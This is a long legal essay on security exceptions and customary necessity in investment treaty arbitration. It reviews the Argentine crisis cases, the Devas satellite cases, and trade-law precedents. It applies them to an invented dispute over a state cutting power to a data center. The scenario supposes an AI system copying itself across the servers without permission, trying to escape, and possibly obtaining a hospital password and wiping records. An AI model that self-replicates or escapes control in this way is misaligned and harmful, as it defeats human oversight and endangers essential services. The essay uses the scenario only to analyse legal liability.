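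The CMS committee decided first, in September 2007. One of its members, James Crawford, had guided the 2001 articles on state responsibility, which include Article 25, through the International Law Commission. The committee found that the tribunal had assumed that Article XI and Article 25 were "on the same footing" without analyzing how they were related. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it called this a manifest error of law. The committee said it would have had to reconsider the award if it had been a court of appeal. According to Mondaq, it found no manifest excess of powers because the tribunal had applied Article XI, though defectively. The committee annulled only the finding on the umbrella clause, which did not affect the damages.

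Argentina still had to pay under an award whose central reasoning the committee had just rejected. The committee's criticism has probably influenced later cases more than the award has. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *CMS v. Argentina* cites the case for the rule that a state can use a treaty defense without meeting the conditions for customary necessity, which is the opposite of what the tribunal decided.

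The Sempra committee took a harder line in June 2010. In ICSID's *Decision on the Argentine Republic’s Application for Annulment of the Award* (2010), it printed the two texts side by side and found that they had little in common beyond a few words. It accepted that custom can help explain the words of a treaty. But Article 25 is about excusing a wrongful act, while a measure under Article XI isn't wrongful at all, so the committee didn't think Article 25 could define "necessary" for the clause. The tribunal had worried about breaking international law into fragments. The committee replied that two states may agree on whatever necessity defense they like, even an unwise one. (When it first quoted Article XI, the committee left out the word "security", which is one of the differences between the two texts. It got the quotation right a few paragraphs later.)

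The committee then had to explain why this was more than a bad interpretation, and it relied on one sentence of the award. In that sentence, the tribunal concluded that because Argentina had failed the customary test, there was "no need to undertake a further judicial review under Article XI". The committee took this to mean that the tribunal had applied Article 25 in place of the treaty. It thought this was obvious from a simple reading, and unanimously annulled the whole award, including the $128 million.

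Sempra had a good answer to this. The tribunal had discussed Article XI at length, accepted that an economic emergency could fall under it, and then held that its conditions were the same as custom's. If the two tests are identical, a state that fails one also fails the other, and there is nothing left to review. The tribunal had therefore interpreted Article XI, though perhaps poorly, and the committee found its reasoning clear enough to follow. The CMS tribunal's reasoning was similar, though it had at least described its task as checking the treaty's conditions as well as custom's.

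A month later, a third committee annulled the main parts of the Enron award because of how the tribunal had handled customary necessity. It did not decide whether the tribunal had been right to equate the two defenses. The tribunal had heard two economists, Sebastián Edwards for the investors and Nouriel Roubini for Argentina. Edwards thought Argentina could have devalued the peso in January 2002 without converting dollar contracts into pesos, if it had also helped people who owed dollars. The tribunal evidently preferred his evidence and concluded that Argentina's measures were not the "only way".

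The committee objected that an economist can say what other policies existed, but not what "only way" means in law. It listed several questions that the tribunal had skipped:

- Does any conceivable alternative defeat the plea, or only one that involves no breach of international law, or a less serious breach?
- Does it matter how well the alternative would have worked? In the committee's example, a state has to choose between an unlawful measure that is 90% likely to be 90% effective and a lawful one that is 50% likely to be 60% effective.
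- Should a tribunal judge the alternatives with hindsight, or by what the government could reasonably have known at the time? And if reasonable people could have disagreed, does the government get the benefit of the doubt?

The committee had a similar complaint about the finding that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. The tribunal had relied on economic evidence about causes without deciding what legally counts as a contribution, such as whether well-meant policies that turn out badly are enough.

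*The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision* (Wilson, 2012) sets out the committee's three grounds for annulment. First, the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers by not really applying customary necessity. Second, its ruling on Article XI, the essential-security clause, also failed because it relied on the tribunal's findings on customary necessity. Third, if the tribunal had applied the right legal test without saying so, it had failed to give its reasons. According to IISD (2010), the committee annulled the parts of the award on defenses and liability, along with the order to pay $106.2 million.

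The committee's questions are good, and any tribunal that hears a data-center case should answer them. Its reason for annulling the award is less convincing. The committee admitted that neither side seemed to have raised these questions before the tribunal. And a tribunal that reads "only way" too literally has surely still applied Article 25. Wilson welcomes the decision as fairer to states but thinks the committees may have exceeded their authority in order to correct bad law.

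The reasoning of the CMS and Sempra tribunals thus did not differ enough to explain why only one of the awards survived. The annulment committees disagreed about how serious an error must be to count as a failure to apply the law, and no higher court could settle the question. The Sempra and Enron annulments also helped Argentina less than they seem to have, because neither committee found that Argentina's measures had been necessary, and an investor whose award has been annulled can take the dispute to a new tribunal.

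### Continental Casualty

By the time of the 2010 annulments, another tribunal had already applied Article XI separately from customary necessity, in a claim brought by the American insurance company Continental Casualty. Continental owned almost all of CNA ART, which sold workers' compensation insurance in Argentina. As the crisis approached, CNA ART's managers moved money into low-risk, dollar-denominated Argentine assets to protect it from a devaluation. From December 2001, the government restricted transfers abroad, converted dollar deposits and debts into pesos, and defaulted on its own debt. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2011) puts the claimed loss at $46.4 million.

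In September 2008, the Continental tribunal held that a measure properly covered by Article XI falls outside the treaty's obligations, and that the clause doesn't carry the strict conditions of customary necessity. It read "public order" to mean public peace, which riots and insurrections threaten, and thought that "essential security interests" could include the health, safety and welfare of the population. It found that the near collapse of the economy, the poverty, the resignations of presidents and the risk of disorder together met this description. The CMS tribunal had counted it against Argentina that the country never completely collapsed. The Continental tribunal thought a state shouldn't have to wait for total collapse, because the clause would be pointless "if there is nothing left to protect".

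The harder question was whether each measure was "necessary". The tribunal borrowed its test from trade law. Its president, Giorgio Sacerdoti, was then also a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a state restrict trade when this is necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting health, and trade judges had worked out in some detail what "necessary" means.

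In trade law, a measure can be necessary without being indispensable, but it must be much closer to indispensable than to merely useful. A tribunal weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much the measure restricts trade, then compares the measure with the alternatives. An alternative counts against the state only if it would conflict less with the state's obligations, would give the state the level of protection it wants, and is something the state could reasonably be expected to use. An alternative that exists only in theory, or that would impose prohibitive costs or technical difficulties, doesn't count.

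In 2007, for example, the Appellate Body accepted that Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tires could be necessary, because old tires catch fire and collect water in which mosquitoes breed. The European Communities had suggested that Brazil improve its waste disposal instead, but the Appellate Body didn't think this would protect Brazilians as well at a reasonable cost. Brazil still lost because it had let in tires from some of its neighbors.

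The Continental tribunal reviewed Argentina's measures one at a time and allowed the government a significant margin of judgment, because "a time of grave crisis is not a time for nice judgments". It found that the freeze on deposits, the conversion into pesos and the default had all contributed to ending the crisis, and that Argentina had no reasonably available alternative. The tribunal also considered whether Argentina should have prevented the crisis with better policies in the 1990s, but was reluctant to blame the government for a currency peg that the International Monetary Fund and many others had praised.

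The exception was a set of treasury bills known as LETEs. In December 2004, three years after the worst of the crisis, Argentina offered their holders a swap that required them to take large losses and give up all their rights, including those under the treaty. The tribunal found this unfair and held that Article XI no longer applied because the country's finances were returning to normal. Customary necessity failed for the same reason. Argentina owed $2.8 million plus interest, about 6% of the claim.

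This doesn't prove that the gas companies would have lost before the same tribunal. Some of Continental's claims failed regardless of Article XI. The government had made its promises about the currency to the public at large, whereas the gas companies had licenses with specific promises. And if the emergency could no longer justify the swap after three years, it presumably couldn't have justified keeping gas tariffs frozen that long either.

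In September 2011, a committee refused both sides' requests for annulment. Continental had complained that the tribunal applied trade law instead of the treaty, which sounds much like the argument that succeeded in the Sempra case. The committee answered that the tribunal had only used trade law to help interpret Article XI. This is defensible, because the tribunal had tested each measure against the words of the clause. But the company Sempra had defended its own tribunal's use of custom in the same way.

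### Is trade law a fair guide?

Desierto objects that trade law belongs to a separate system. The Vienna Convention directs interpreters to the text, its context, its purpose and a limited set of other materials, and she thinks the tribunal went well beyond them. She also rejects using customary necessity to supplement the clause. In her view, Article XI concerns only what the United States and Argentina owe each other and can't remove a state's duties to investors. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the wording, because the clause begins "This Treaty" and the treaty includes those duties.

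The comparison with trade law calls for caution for two other reasons. The tribunal justified it by tracing the clause to older American commerce treaties, which in turn reflected Article XX of the GATT, but the GATT deals with essential security in Article XXI. The remedies also differ. A state that loses a trade dispute normally has to change its law for the future but doesn't pay for past losses. If a tribunal adopts a lenient trade test in an investment case, an investor may be left with hundreds of millions of dollars in losses and no compensation.

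The best reply is that a tribunal has to give the word "necessary" some meaning, and trade judges have the most experience applying it to economic measures. The United States and Argentina both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so its rules are arguably relevant rules under the Vienna Convention. The comparison with trade law is also closer for public order than for security. As Kurtz points out, the WTO's agreement on services has an exception for measures necessary to maintain public order, and trade judges applied it in a dispute over internet gambling.

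A tribunal could derive most of this test from the treaty's text alone, without relying on trade law. In ordinary English, a measure can be necessary even if someone can imagine an alternative, but it usually isn't necessary if an equally good and less harmful option was available.

The rule that an alternative must give the state its chosen level of protection is more questionable. It makes sense for tires, but a government that fears a dangerous AI system could say that it accepts no risk of escape, and then hardly any milder measure would qualify. Trade judges have some protection against this because they also ask whether the state was consistent, which is how Brazil lost. An arbitral tribunal could likewise ask whether the government had applied the same zero-risk policy to domestic data centers.

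### Later tribunals

In El Paso v. Argentina (2011), an American energy company sued under the same treaty over the same crisis. The tribunal examined Article XI as a separate defense and accepted that an economic crisis could threaten essential security interests. But a majority held that a state can't use the clause if it substantially contributed to the emergency, and found that Argentina had done so, partly by failing to control its spending and debt. The tribunal ordered Argentina to pay about $43 million.

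Article XI doesn't contain the word "contributed". The tribunal relied on the general principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, and treated the condition in Article 25 as one example of it. It therefore applied one of the strictest customary conditions to the clause without applying the others. I don't expect every tribunal to follow this, since the principle is about fault and a mistaken economic policy is not obviously a wrong.

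Two later cases arose from India's 2011 decision to cancel a contract that gave a company called Devas the use of satellite capacity and radio spectrum. India canceled it partly because the armed forces wanted the spectrum, and investors sued under different treaties. In CC/Devas v. India (2016), the treaty's clause covered action "directed to" the protection of essential security interests and did not use the word "necessary". The majority held that the clause protected India for the 60% of the spectrum reserved for military use, but not for the other 40%.

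India's treaty with Germany, at issue in Deutsche Telekom v. India (2017), did use the word "necessary". The tribunal asked whether the cancellation was aimed mainly at security and objectively required for it, taking reasonable alternatives into account. It did not apply the conditions of customary necessity, and it rejected India's defense. These rulings suggest that tribunals now usually start from the words of the clause, and that a small difference in wording can matter greatly. The cases also resemble a data-center dispute more closely than a gas-pipeline dispute does, because the state had a security reason for taking back part of a technical asset but perhaps not all of it.

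### The invented shutdown under both tests

Suppose the treaty between states A and B has a clause worded like Article XI, and the operator can prove that the whole 120-day shutdown would break a treaty promise if the clause did not exist. The operator lost $300 million in hardware on the first day, $49 million in income up to day 45, and $82 million after that.

Suppose also that officials could have stopped the AI system without cutting the data center's power, but only by disconnecting the whole region from the internet for two days. This would have been lawful and effective, but it would also have shut down hospital records, card payments and much else. A lawful alternative defeats a plea of customary necessity even if it costs more, so on a literal reading state B would lose its defense and owe the whole loss of about $432 million (the parts above add up to $431 million because they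 are rounded). A tribunal that read the customary conditions into the clause would reach the same figure.

Under the trade-law test, disconnecting a region is far too great a burden to count as a reasonable alternative. Stopping the system was an important aim and cutting the power achieved it. The clause would then cover the first 45 days, including the ruined hardware, and state B would owe only the $82 million. The choice between the two tests would change what state B owes by about $349 million, which is the hardware plus the first 45 days' income.

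The tests don't always give different results:

| What the evidence shows | Customary necessity | Clause with the trade-law test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing milder would have stopped the system | Probably excused | Covered |
| A milder step would have worked, but at an extreme cost | Not excused | Covered |
| A milder step might have worked, with a real risk of escape | Unsettled | Probably covered |
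| A milder step was easy and just as safe | Not excused | Not covered |
| State B's own laboratory had carelessly released the system | Not excused | Covered on the wording, but not if the tribunal follows El Paso |
| Officials left the power off after day 45 without checking the servers | Not excused | Not covered |

The third row is perhaps the most likely in practice, and it raises the Enron committee's question about a lawful measure that is less likely to work. An orderly shutdown would have saved the hardware, but it would have given the system another hour to copy itself elsewhere. Under customary law, a tribunal would first have to decide whether a riskier option counts as an alternative. Under the trade-law test, state B could answer that it was entitled to a higher level of protection, at least if it had treated its domestic data centers the same way.

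After the danger had passed, state B's position resembles Argentina's when it restructured the treasury bills in 2004. The clause might still cover a little more than the first 45 days, because experts established only later that the danger ended on day 45. If the tribunal accepted that careful officials would have needed until day 60 to check the servers, the $82 million would fall to about $66 million.

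## Can a state decide for itself that its security required the shutdown?

Under a clause worded like Article XI, a tribunal would decide for itself whether state B needed to cut the power. Many newer treaties leave at least part of that decision to the government. Lawyers call a security clause self-judging if it covers measures that the state "considers" necessary, and this wording limits what a tribunal may review. A few treaties go further and bar arbitrators from reviewing the matter at all.

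### Four wordings

| Wording of the clause | Examples | Who decides whether security required the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| "measures necessary" for essential security | US–Argentina (1991), US–Bahrain (1999) | The tribunal |
| action "directed to" essential security | India–Mauritius (1998) | The tribunal, but it looks mainly at the aim |
| measures "that it considers necessary" | US–Uruguay (2005), US–Rwanda (2008), US–Mexico–Canada | The state, if it acts in good faith |
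| "considers necessary", plus a bar on review | India–Israel (2026) | The state |

In 2009 UNCTAD sorted security clauses into much the same four groups, according to PCA's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits*, the 2016 ruling in CC/Devas v. India. (The Permanent Court of Arbitration, or PCA, administered the case.)

The United States used the word "necessary" alone in its treaties of the 1990s. Its 2004 model treaty put "it considers" before "necessary", and the treaties with Uruguay and Rwanda follow that model. Those two treaties also let a state withhold any information if it determines that disclosure would harm its essential security. A government could use this provision to keep its technical evidence about an AI system secret.

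The US–Mexico–Canada agreement has the same wording. Its predecessor, the North American Free Trade Agreement, also let each government judge what was necessary, but only for measures connected with arms, nuclear non-proliferation, or war and other emergencies in international relations. The new agreement has no such list, so a government could invoke its security clause over a purely domestic AI emergency. Governments may seldom need the clause, because only American investors in Mexico and Mexican investors in the United States can bring claims under the agreement, and most of them can complain only of discrimination or an outright taking. Unless it could prove discrimination, a Mexican company whose Texas data center went without power for four months would probably lose its case before the tribunal reached the security clause.

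India and Israel changed the wording of their security clause in an investment treaty that took effect on July 4, 2026. The 1996 treaty covered "measures necessary" for essential security, while the new one covers measures a state "considers necessary", according to *The New India-Israel Bilateral Investment Treaty Enters into Force* (2026), a client note by the Israeli law firm Gornitzky. An annex also stops tribunals from reviewing a state's use of the clause. *Israel-India Bilateral Investment Agreement Enters Into Force*, by the Israeli firm S. Horowitz, describes such decisions as non-justiciable, meaning that no tribunal may rule on them. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel bilateral investment agreement comes into force* reports that this applies even in compensation claims.

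### Why Article XI was open to review

Argentina argued that Article XI was self-judging, although the article does not contain the words "it considers". *Witness Statement of Anne-Marie Slaughter and William Burke-White*, by Argentina's experts in the El Paso case, defended this reading. It began with the text, which does not specify who decides whether a measure is necessary. One of the investor's experts, Arthur Watts, had accepted that the text was "capable of a variety of meanings". When a text is ambiguous, the Vienna Convention allows an interpreter to look at how the treaty came about.

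Argentina's best evidence dated from the summer of 1992, when the State Department sent the Senate a model treaty with a security clause identical to Argentina's and a description of each article. According to the description, each government had discretion to decide whether the clause applied, and American negotiators pointed out its "self-judging nature" in each negotiation. Slaughter and Burke-White reasoned that Argentina's treaty followed the same model, and that the letter sending it to the Senate gave no sign that its clause meant anything different. They still thought a tribunal should check that the government had acted in good faith.

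None of the six tribunals in CMS, LG&E, Enron, Sempra, Continental Casualty and El Paso accepted that Article XI of the treaty between the United States and Argentina was self-judging. Their main reason was that states know how to write a self-judging clause when they want one. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice had contrasted an older American commerce treaty, which covered "necessary" measures, with the GATT's security exception, which covers action that a state "considers necessary". The court therefore decided for itself whether the American trade embargo on Nicaragua had been necessary, and found that it had not. The United States signed the treaty with Argentina five years after that ruling, so its negotiators had time to take it into account.

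The 1992 description reflects the State Department's view that year, but Argentina had signed the treaty in November 1991. The LG&E tribunal asked what both governments had understood at signature, and one government's later explanation to its own legislature is weak evidence of that. The United States also showed in June 1992 that it could put the point in writing, by agreeing a protocol with Russia that expressly called their treaty's security clause self-judging.

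Bahrain would have a somewhat better argument. Its treaty with the United States also contains only the word "necessary", but in its commentary on that treaty, the State Department describes security measures as self-judging, while expecting each side to act in good faith. An American operator would have to argue that its own government was wrong about the treaty. A tribunal might still follow the text, especially if there was no evidence that Bahrain had shared the American view.

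The LG&E tribunal thought it made little difference whether Argentina could judge its own security needs, because a review of Argentina's good faith would have been much like the full review the tribunal carried out. Later rulings suggest that the difference between the two reviews is larger than the tribunal thought.

### What good-faith review leaves

The WTO panel report in Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) gives the most detailed account of good-faith review. From 2016, Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory by road or rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia invoked the GATT's security exception. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review the matter, and the United States, a third party in the case, took a similar view.

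The panel reviewed Russia's use of the exception anyway. The exception covers only certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations", and the panel held that it could decide as a matter of fact whether one existed. It readily found an emergency between Russia and Ukraine. The panel let Russia decide what was necessary, but held that good faith required two things. A state must describe its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and it must be at least plausible that the measure protects them. Russia had described its interests vaguely, but the panel accepted the description because the emergency was so close to war, and it ruled in Russia's favor.

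A state can fail even this lenient test. In 2020 another panel considered how Saudi Arabia had treated a Qatari broadcaster after cutting ties with Qatar. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, because this helped to end contact between the two countries. But it saw no plausible security reason for refusing to prosecute a pirate service that was stealing the broadcaster's signal. Saudi Arabia appealed and the two governments later ended the dispute, so the ruling never took legal effect. Similarly, state B could easily connect a power cut with stopping an AI system that runs on the servers, but it would have more trouble explaining why it also gave the operator's land to a local competitor.

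Investment tribunals have been at least as deferential. In Global Telecom v. Canada (2020), Canada had blocked an Egyptian company from converting its non-voting shares in a Canadian mobile business into voting shares, citing national security. The tribunal showed "significant deference" to that decision, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, and a majority rejected all the company's claims. This part of the ruling mainly concerned whether Canada had treated the company fairly. A state may therefore receive deference when a tribunal decides whether it breached the treaty, even if the treaty has no self-judging clause.

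The tribunal in Seda v. Colombia (2024) considered a security exception that appears to leave nothing to review. American investors were building a luxury development near Medellín when Colombian prosecutors moved to confiscate the land, which they linked to organized crime. The investors blamed corruption in the prosecutors' office. The trade agreement between the United States and Colombia has an exception for measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security, and under a footnote, if a state invokes it, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The tribunal still seems to have checked, lightly, whether Colombia acted in good faith. It was satisfied that Colombia had, and dismissed the claims.

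Mondaq's *The India-Israel BIT* notes that tribunals have tried to keep some power to review a state's decision even when they accept that a clause is self-judging. The annex to the India–Israel treaty may test how far they will go, because it forbids such review. An Israeli operator in India would probably need proof of flagrant bad faith before a tribunal would consider reviewing the government's decision.

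### Two rulings on one satellite contract

India's cancellation of the Devas contract is the closest technology precedent for a data-center shutdown. In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease 70 MHz of radio spectrum on two satellites to Devas, which planned to provide broadband and audio-visual services. Antrix promised Devas exclusive use of the capacity during the contract. Devas paid about $13 million in advance fees, and Deutsche Telekom bought a stake in Devas in 2008.

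On February 17, 2011, the Indian cabinet's security committee decided to annul Antrix's contract with Devas. It cited the needs of the armed forces and paramilitary forces, but also those of railways, public utilities and society in general. Antrix terminated the contract eight days later. Three Mauritian shareholders in Devas then sued India under its treaty with Mauritius, and Deutsche Telekom sued under the treaty with Germany.

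India accepted that the "directed to" clause in its treaty with Mauritius did not let it end the case merely by declaring that it considered its actions essential to security. The investors wanted the CC/Devas tribunal to require proof that the cancellation was necessary, but the tribunal refused to read the word "necessary" into a clause from which the two governments had omitted it. It also rejected the argument that the conditions of Article 25 applied through another provision, which gives investors the benefit of more favorable rules of international law.

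UNCTAD had written that clauses of this kind come very close to being self-judging in practice. The tribunal thought this went too far, because the security interest still had to be "essential", which it took to mean indispensable. It was less clear about the burden of proof. It required India to establish that the measure related to essential security, but it also granted India a "wide measure of deference" and put a heavy burden on any investor challenging a security decision. Such an investor would have to show, for instance, that the government acted in bad faith or without authority, or that the measure had nothing to do with essential security.

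The cancellation had plainly served several purposes, so the majority divided it. They held that India had expropriated only the 40% that the clause did not protect. The other 60% seems to have been their estimate of how much of the leased spectrum the security services could reasonably need. One arbitrator, David Haigh, dissented in part, and Dutch courts later dismissed India's attempt to set the award aside, according to the case summary *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd., Devas Employees Mauritius Private Limited*.

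The three arbitrators agreed that India had also treated the investors unfairly. IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) explains that officials had not told the investors about the decision to annul the contract. India's space commission had called for the annulment in July 2010, seven months before the cabinet committee acted. A genuine security need for the spectrum did not justify leaving the investors uninformed for that long.

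Germany's treaty with India allows prohibitions and restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal gave India some deference, but it reviewed the government's internal papers almost meeting by meeting to test India's claim of necessity.

The documents did not help India's case much. At a meeting in December 2009, the military asked for more spectrum, and the space agency replied that it had none left to give. The military then agreed to explore other options. Nobody suggested that its needs were incompatible with the Devas contract. The following spring, during a larger scandal over telecom licenses, newspapers reported that Devas had secretly obtained valuable spectrum. By June, officials were asking lawyers how to end the contract. They mentioned strategic needs, but also train-tracking, distance learning, fairness to competing companies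 and penalty terms they considered too harsh.

In July 2010 a government lawyer advised that the contract's clause on events beyond Antrix's control offered the safest way to end it, and that a cabinet policy decision would count as such an event. The paper submitted to the cabinet committee gave strategic and social needs as the grounds for approval. But in April 2011 the cabinet secretary told the prime minister in a secret note that the contract was cancelled because of a lack of transparency and a one-sided division of risk. None of the senior officials most closely involved gave evidence to the tribunal. India's witnesses said that one of them, the retired head of the space agency, was "terribly busy".

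India's conduct after the cancellation damaged its defense just as much. The committee had taken the spectrum from Devas without reserving it for the armed forces, and ministries argued over it for almost four years. In January 2015 the cabinet assigned part of the band to defense. Only 10 of the 70 MHz leased to Devas fell in that part, and the evidence did not make clear who would get the other 60. The tribunal accepted that the military's needs were essential security interests, but it rejected India's defense entirely because a measure that left open who would use the spectrum could not have been necessary to protect them.

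The two tribunals later ordered India to pay about $93 million to Deutsche Telekom and about $111 million to the Mauritian shareholders, before interest.

The difference in wording explains much of the split, since it is easier to show that a decision was directed to security than that security required it. But the tribunals also treated mixed motives differently. The CC/Devas majority divided the measure, while the Deutsche Telekom tribunal looked for its main purpose and judged it as a whole. This is slightly odd, because "to the extent necessary" fits a partial defense better than "directed to" does. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal might have protected part of the cancellation if India had proved that the military needed a particular part of the spectrum.

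Dividing the measure is fairer to a government that had one good reason among several bad ones, but the resulting figure is very hard to check, and neither treaty contains a method for calculating it. The Deutsche Telekom approach is harsher, but a government can prepare for it by recording its reasons at the time and then acting in line with them.

### Huawei, Nexperia and Hikvision

Several Chinese technology companies are challenging security measures in Europe and Canada. The most advanced case is Huawei's against Sweden, which excluded the company from its 5G networks in 2020. *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* (Saliba 2024) reports that Huawei accuses Sweden of expropriation, discrimination and unfair treatment. The arbitration was still under way in spring 2026, according to White & Case, and no award appears to be public yet.

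Like most bilateral treaties, the 1982 treaty between China and Sweden appears to have no security clause. Sweden would therefore have to use its security concerns to show that it treated Huawei fairly and had good grounds for excluding it. Its only other defense would be necessity under customary international law, which requires a grave and imminent peril, and a state that acts on a general risk of espionage would struggle to prove one.

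The Nexperia dispute is at an earlier stage. The Dutch government based its emergency order of September 2025 on a law about the availability of goods. It alleged that Nexperia, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Wingtech, had improperly moved production assets, money and intellectual property out of Europe. The minister suspended the order that November, but Wingtech did not regain control because an Amsterdam court had appointed an interim chief executive and placed most of the shares in trust. Wingtech has sent the Netherlands a notice of dispute under the Chinese-Dutch treaty. In the spring, White & Case reported that the Dutch court case was continuing, and there appears to have been no treaty award since.

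The Netherlands could argue that Wingtech's losses came mainly from the court and not from the security order. A state is also responsible for its courts under international law, but investors usually find it harder to win claims over judgments than over ministers' decisions. A data-center operator could face the same argument if officials kept the power off for a week and a judge then extended the closure for months.

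Canada's order against Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, is the closest example to a shutdown. In June 2025 Canada ordered the company to cease all operations there because it feared that Chinese law could oblige Hikvision to help China's security services. Hikvision went to the Canadian courts and threatened a treaty claim. The Canada–China treaty lets each state judge what is necessary for its security, but only in situations like those listed in the GATT, such as an emergency in international relations. Canada would have to show that its tensions with China amounted to such an emergency. The treaty may also exclude some decisions under Canada's investment-screening law from arbitration.

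These disputes show that governments will shut out a foreign technology company because of what it might do, before it has caused any known damage. They don't yet show whether tribunals will accept this. Sweden and Canada were worried about who controlled the technology. State B can present a tribunal with a more specific threat, because it found an AI system already copying itself across the servers. But the Chinese-owned companies can argue that officials had time to consider milder measures, and so could an operator whose data center stayed shut down for 120 days.

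### What state B would have to prove

The wording matters most for the $300 million of hardware that the sudden power cut ruined. If the clause covers only "necessary" measures, the tribunal would decide whether an orderly shutdown would have been just as safe. If it covers measures that state B "considers necessary", the state could be protected even if its officials were wrong, provided they honestly believed an orderly shutdown was too risky.

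| Wording | What state B would have to prove | The 75 days after the danger passed |
|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | Security required the power cut, and no reasonable alternative would have worked | Covered only for as long as careful officials needed to check the servers |
| "directed to" | The power cut was aimed at an essential security interest | Covered if officials were still acting against the AI system, even if they were slower than necessary |
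| "considers necessary" | Officials honestly believed the power cut was needed, and it could plausibly protect a genuine security interest | Covered until officials knew that the danger was over |
| "considers necessary", plus a bar on review | State B invoked the clause, perhaps with a minimum of good faith | Probably covered |

The table assumes that officials acted only for security. Suppose instead that the region ran short of electricity after day 45, and officials kept the data center off partly to finish checking the servers and partly to save power for homes and factories. The operator lost $82 million in that period. Under a "necessary" clause, a tribunal that followed Deutsche Telekom would identify the main purpose of keeping the data center off. If that was saving electricity, state B would owe the full amount.

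A tribunal that followed CC/Devas under a "directed to" clause might divide the period. If it attributed 60% of the closure to security, state B would owe 40% of the loss, or about $33 million. The arbitrators would have even less basis for choosing a percentage than in CC/Devas, because a building's closure can't be divided into measurable amounts the way spectrum can.

Under a "considers necessary" clause, the operator would have to show that security had become a pretext. The electricity shortage alone wouldn't prove this, since officials can honestly worry about security and electricity at the same time. An email exchange from day 50 probably would prove it if an engineer reported that the servers were clean and a minister replied that they should stay off until the weather cooled. State B might refuse to produce the emails on security grounds, as the American wording allows, but it would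 then have little evidence that its officials had believed the danger was continuing.

If the treaty also barred review, as the India–Israel treaty does, even that email might not be enough, because the tribunal would first have to decide that it was allowed to consider good faith.

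## Would a dangerous AI system on the servers meet the tests?

Lawyers can only infer from rulings about other dangers how state B would fare in an AI emergency. They can be fairly confident that stopping the system would protect an interest important enough for a necessity defense. They can be much less sure that officials had to cut the power, because that depends on technical facts that arbitrators have not yet had to consider.

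### What was state B protecting?

"Safety from AI" is probably too vague to be an essential interest. State B would do better to name what the system threatened, such as hospitals, card payments or the power grid. It would also have to show how the system threatened them. An AI system that copies itself across a data center without permission is, at first, mainly a problem for the operator and its customers. It becomes a problem for the state once it attacks something outside the data center or looks likely to.

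Once that connection is made, the security interest should be easy to establish. The LG&E and Continental tribunals accepted economic collapse as a security matter. In Seda v. Colombia, the case about the confiscated land near Medellín, the tribunal listed keeping essential services running and protecting the environment among its examples of essential security interests.

Kapasi's *Climate Change as a Security Interest* (2026) uses these rulings to argue that a state could defend limits on fossil fuels under a security clause. The paper reasons that climate change worsens wars, migration and food shortages, and so threatens a state's basic functions even without an enemy attack. No state has yet tried this defense in a climate case. The closest case is Discovery Global v. Slovakia, in which an American company claimed $2.11 billion, alleging that Slovakia had obstructed its drilling for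 oil and gas. Slovakia said it was protecting its drinking water, and relied on a clause with the same wording as Article XI. The tribunal ruled for Slovakia in January 2025 because the company had not proved its claims. But it rejected the security defense because it found that Slovakia's measures had not been necessary, and it did not decide whether drinking water was an essential security interest.

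State B's case is easier to make than the climate argument if the system has already interfered with a hospital, because the harm is direct and has happened. If the system has only copied itself, state B is asking the tribunal to accept a prediction of harm, and the dispute is then about how good that prediction was.

### How certain must the danger be?

Customary necessity requires a grave and imminent peril, and the leading authority on that requirement is Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros, the case about the dams on the Danube. Hungary feared that the dams would endanger Budapest's drinking water and damage the wildlife of a large wetland upstream. The International Court of Justice held that a state must prove a peril "duly established at the relevant point in time", and that fear of a possible peril is not enough. To be imminent, a peril must be close, which goes far beyond being possible. But the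 court accepted that a distant harm can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that there was too little data to evaluate the environmental effects, and that a reliable forecast would take at least five years of monitoring after the work at Gabčíkovo was finished. The court saw no sign in this report that anyone had identified a definite danger. Both governments filed a great deal of scientific material, but the court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity without deciding whose science was better.

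A government that closed a data center because prominent researchers had warned about future AI systems would be in much the same position as Hungary. Kapasi concedes that climate change raises a similar problem under customary international law, because it may be grave but is "not exactly imminent". State B has a stronger case because its officials saw the system copying itself, which is evidence of something already under way.

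Experts could agree that the system was gravely dangerous without being able to say whether it would disable one hospital or a hundred, or how likely either was. I think a tribunal should be more willing to accept this uncertainty than Hungary's, because Article 25 requires a grave peril but doesn't require the state to quantify it. When the Torrey Canyon was leaking oil, the British government didn't need to know how many beaches the oil would reach.

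Trade law gives the state some support. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos, saying that a government need not quantify a health risk and may rely in good faith on a respectable minority of scientists. A tribunal that borrows its test from trade law, as the Continental tribunal did, could easily adopt this reasoning too. But asbestos had been killing people for decades, and doctors knew how. The operator's expert would point out that the state's AI expert was describing a kind of harm that, in many cases, has never happened.

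Suppose engineers told ministers that the system had a one-in-ten chance of wiping the region's hospital records within a day. Most people responsible for a hospital would find that risk intolerable, but an operator's lawyer reading the Danube judgment literally would call it a mere possibility. State B's best answer is that the peril was the spreading system, which certainly existed, and that the 10% is the chance of only one of the things it might have done next. The operator would also dispute the figure, with some reason, because there have been too few incidents to calculate one. State B would need to show the evidence for the estimate, for example that the system had already obtained a password for the hospital's network.

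State B could also argue that the law has changed since 1997. Environmental lawyers now give more weight to the precautionary principle, which supports action against serious harm before the science is settled. An arbitrator might apply this principle to software, though I wouldn't expect many to relax the imminence requirement on that basis alone.

### What could state B prove, and when?

Lawyers argue that a state should have to prove its own defense partly because it often knows the most about the emergency. That may not be true in an AI emergency. The data center operator holds many of the server records, and its customer, the company running the AI system, knows more than the operator or the state about what the system was supposed to be doing.

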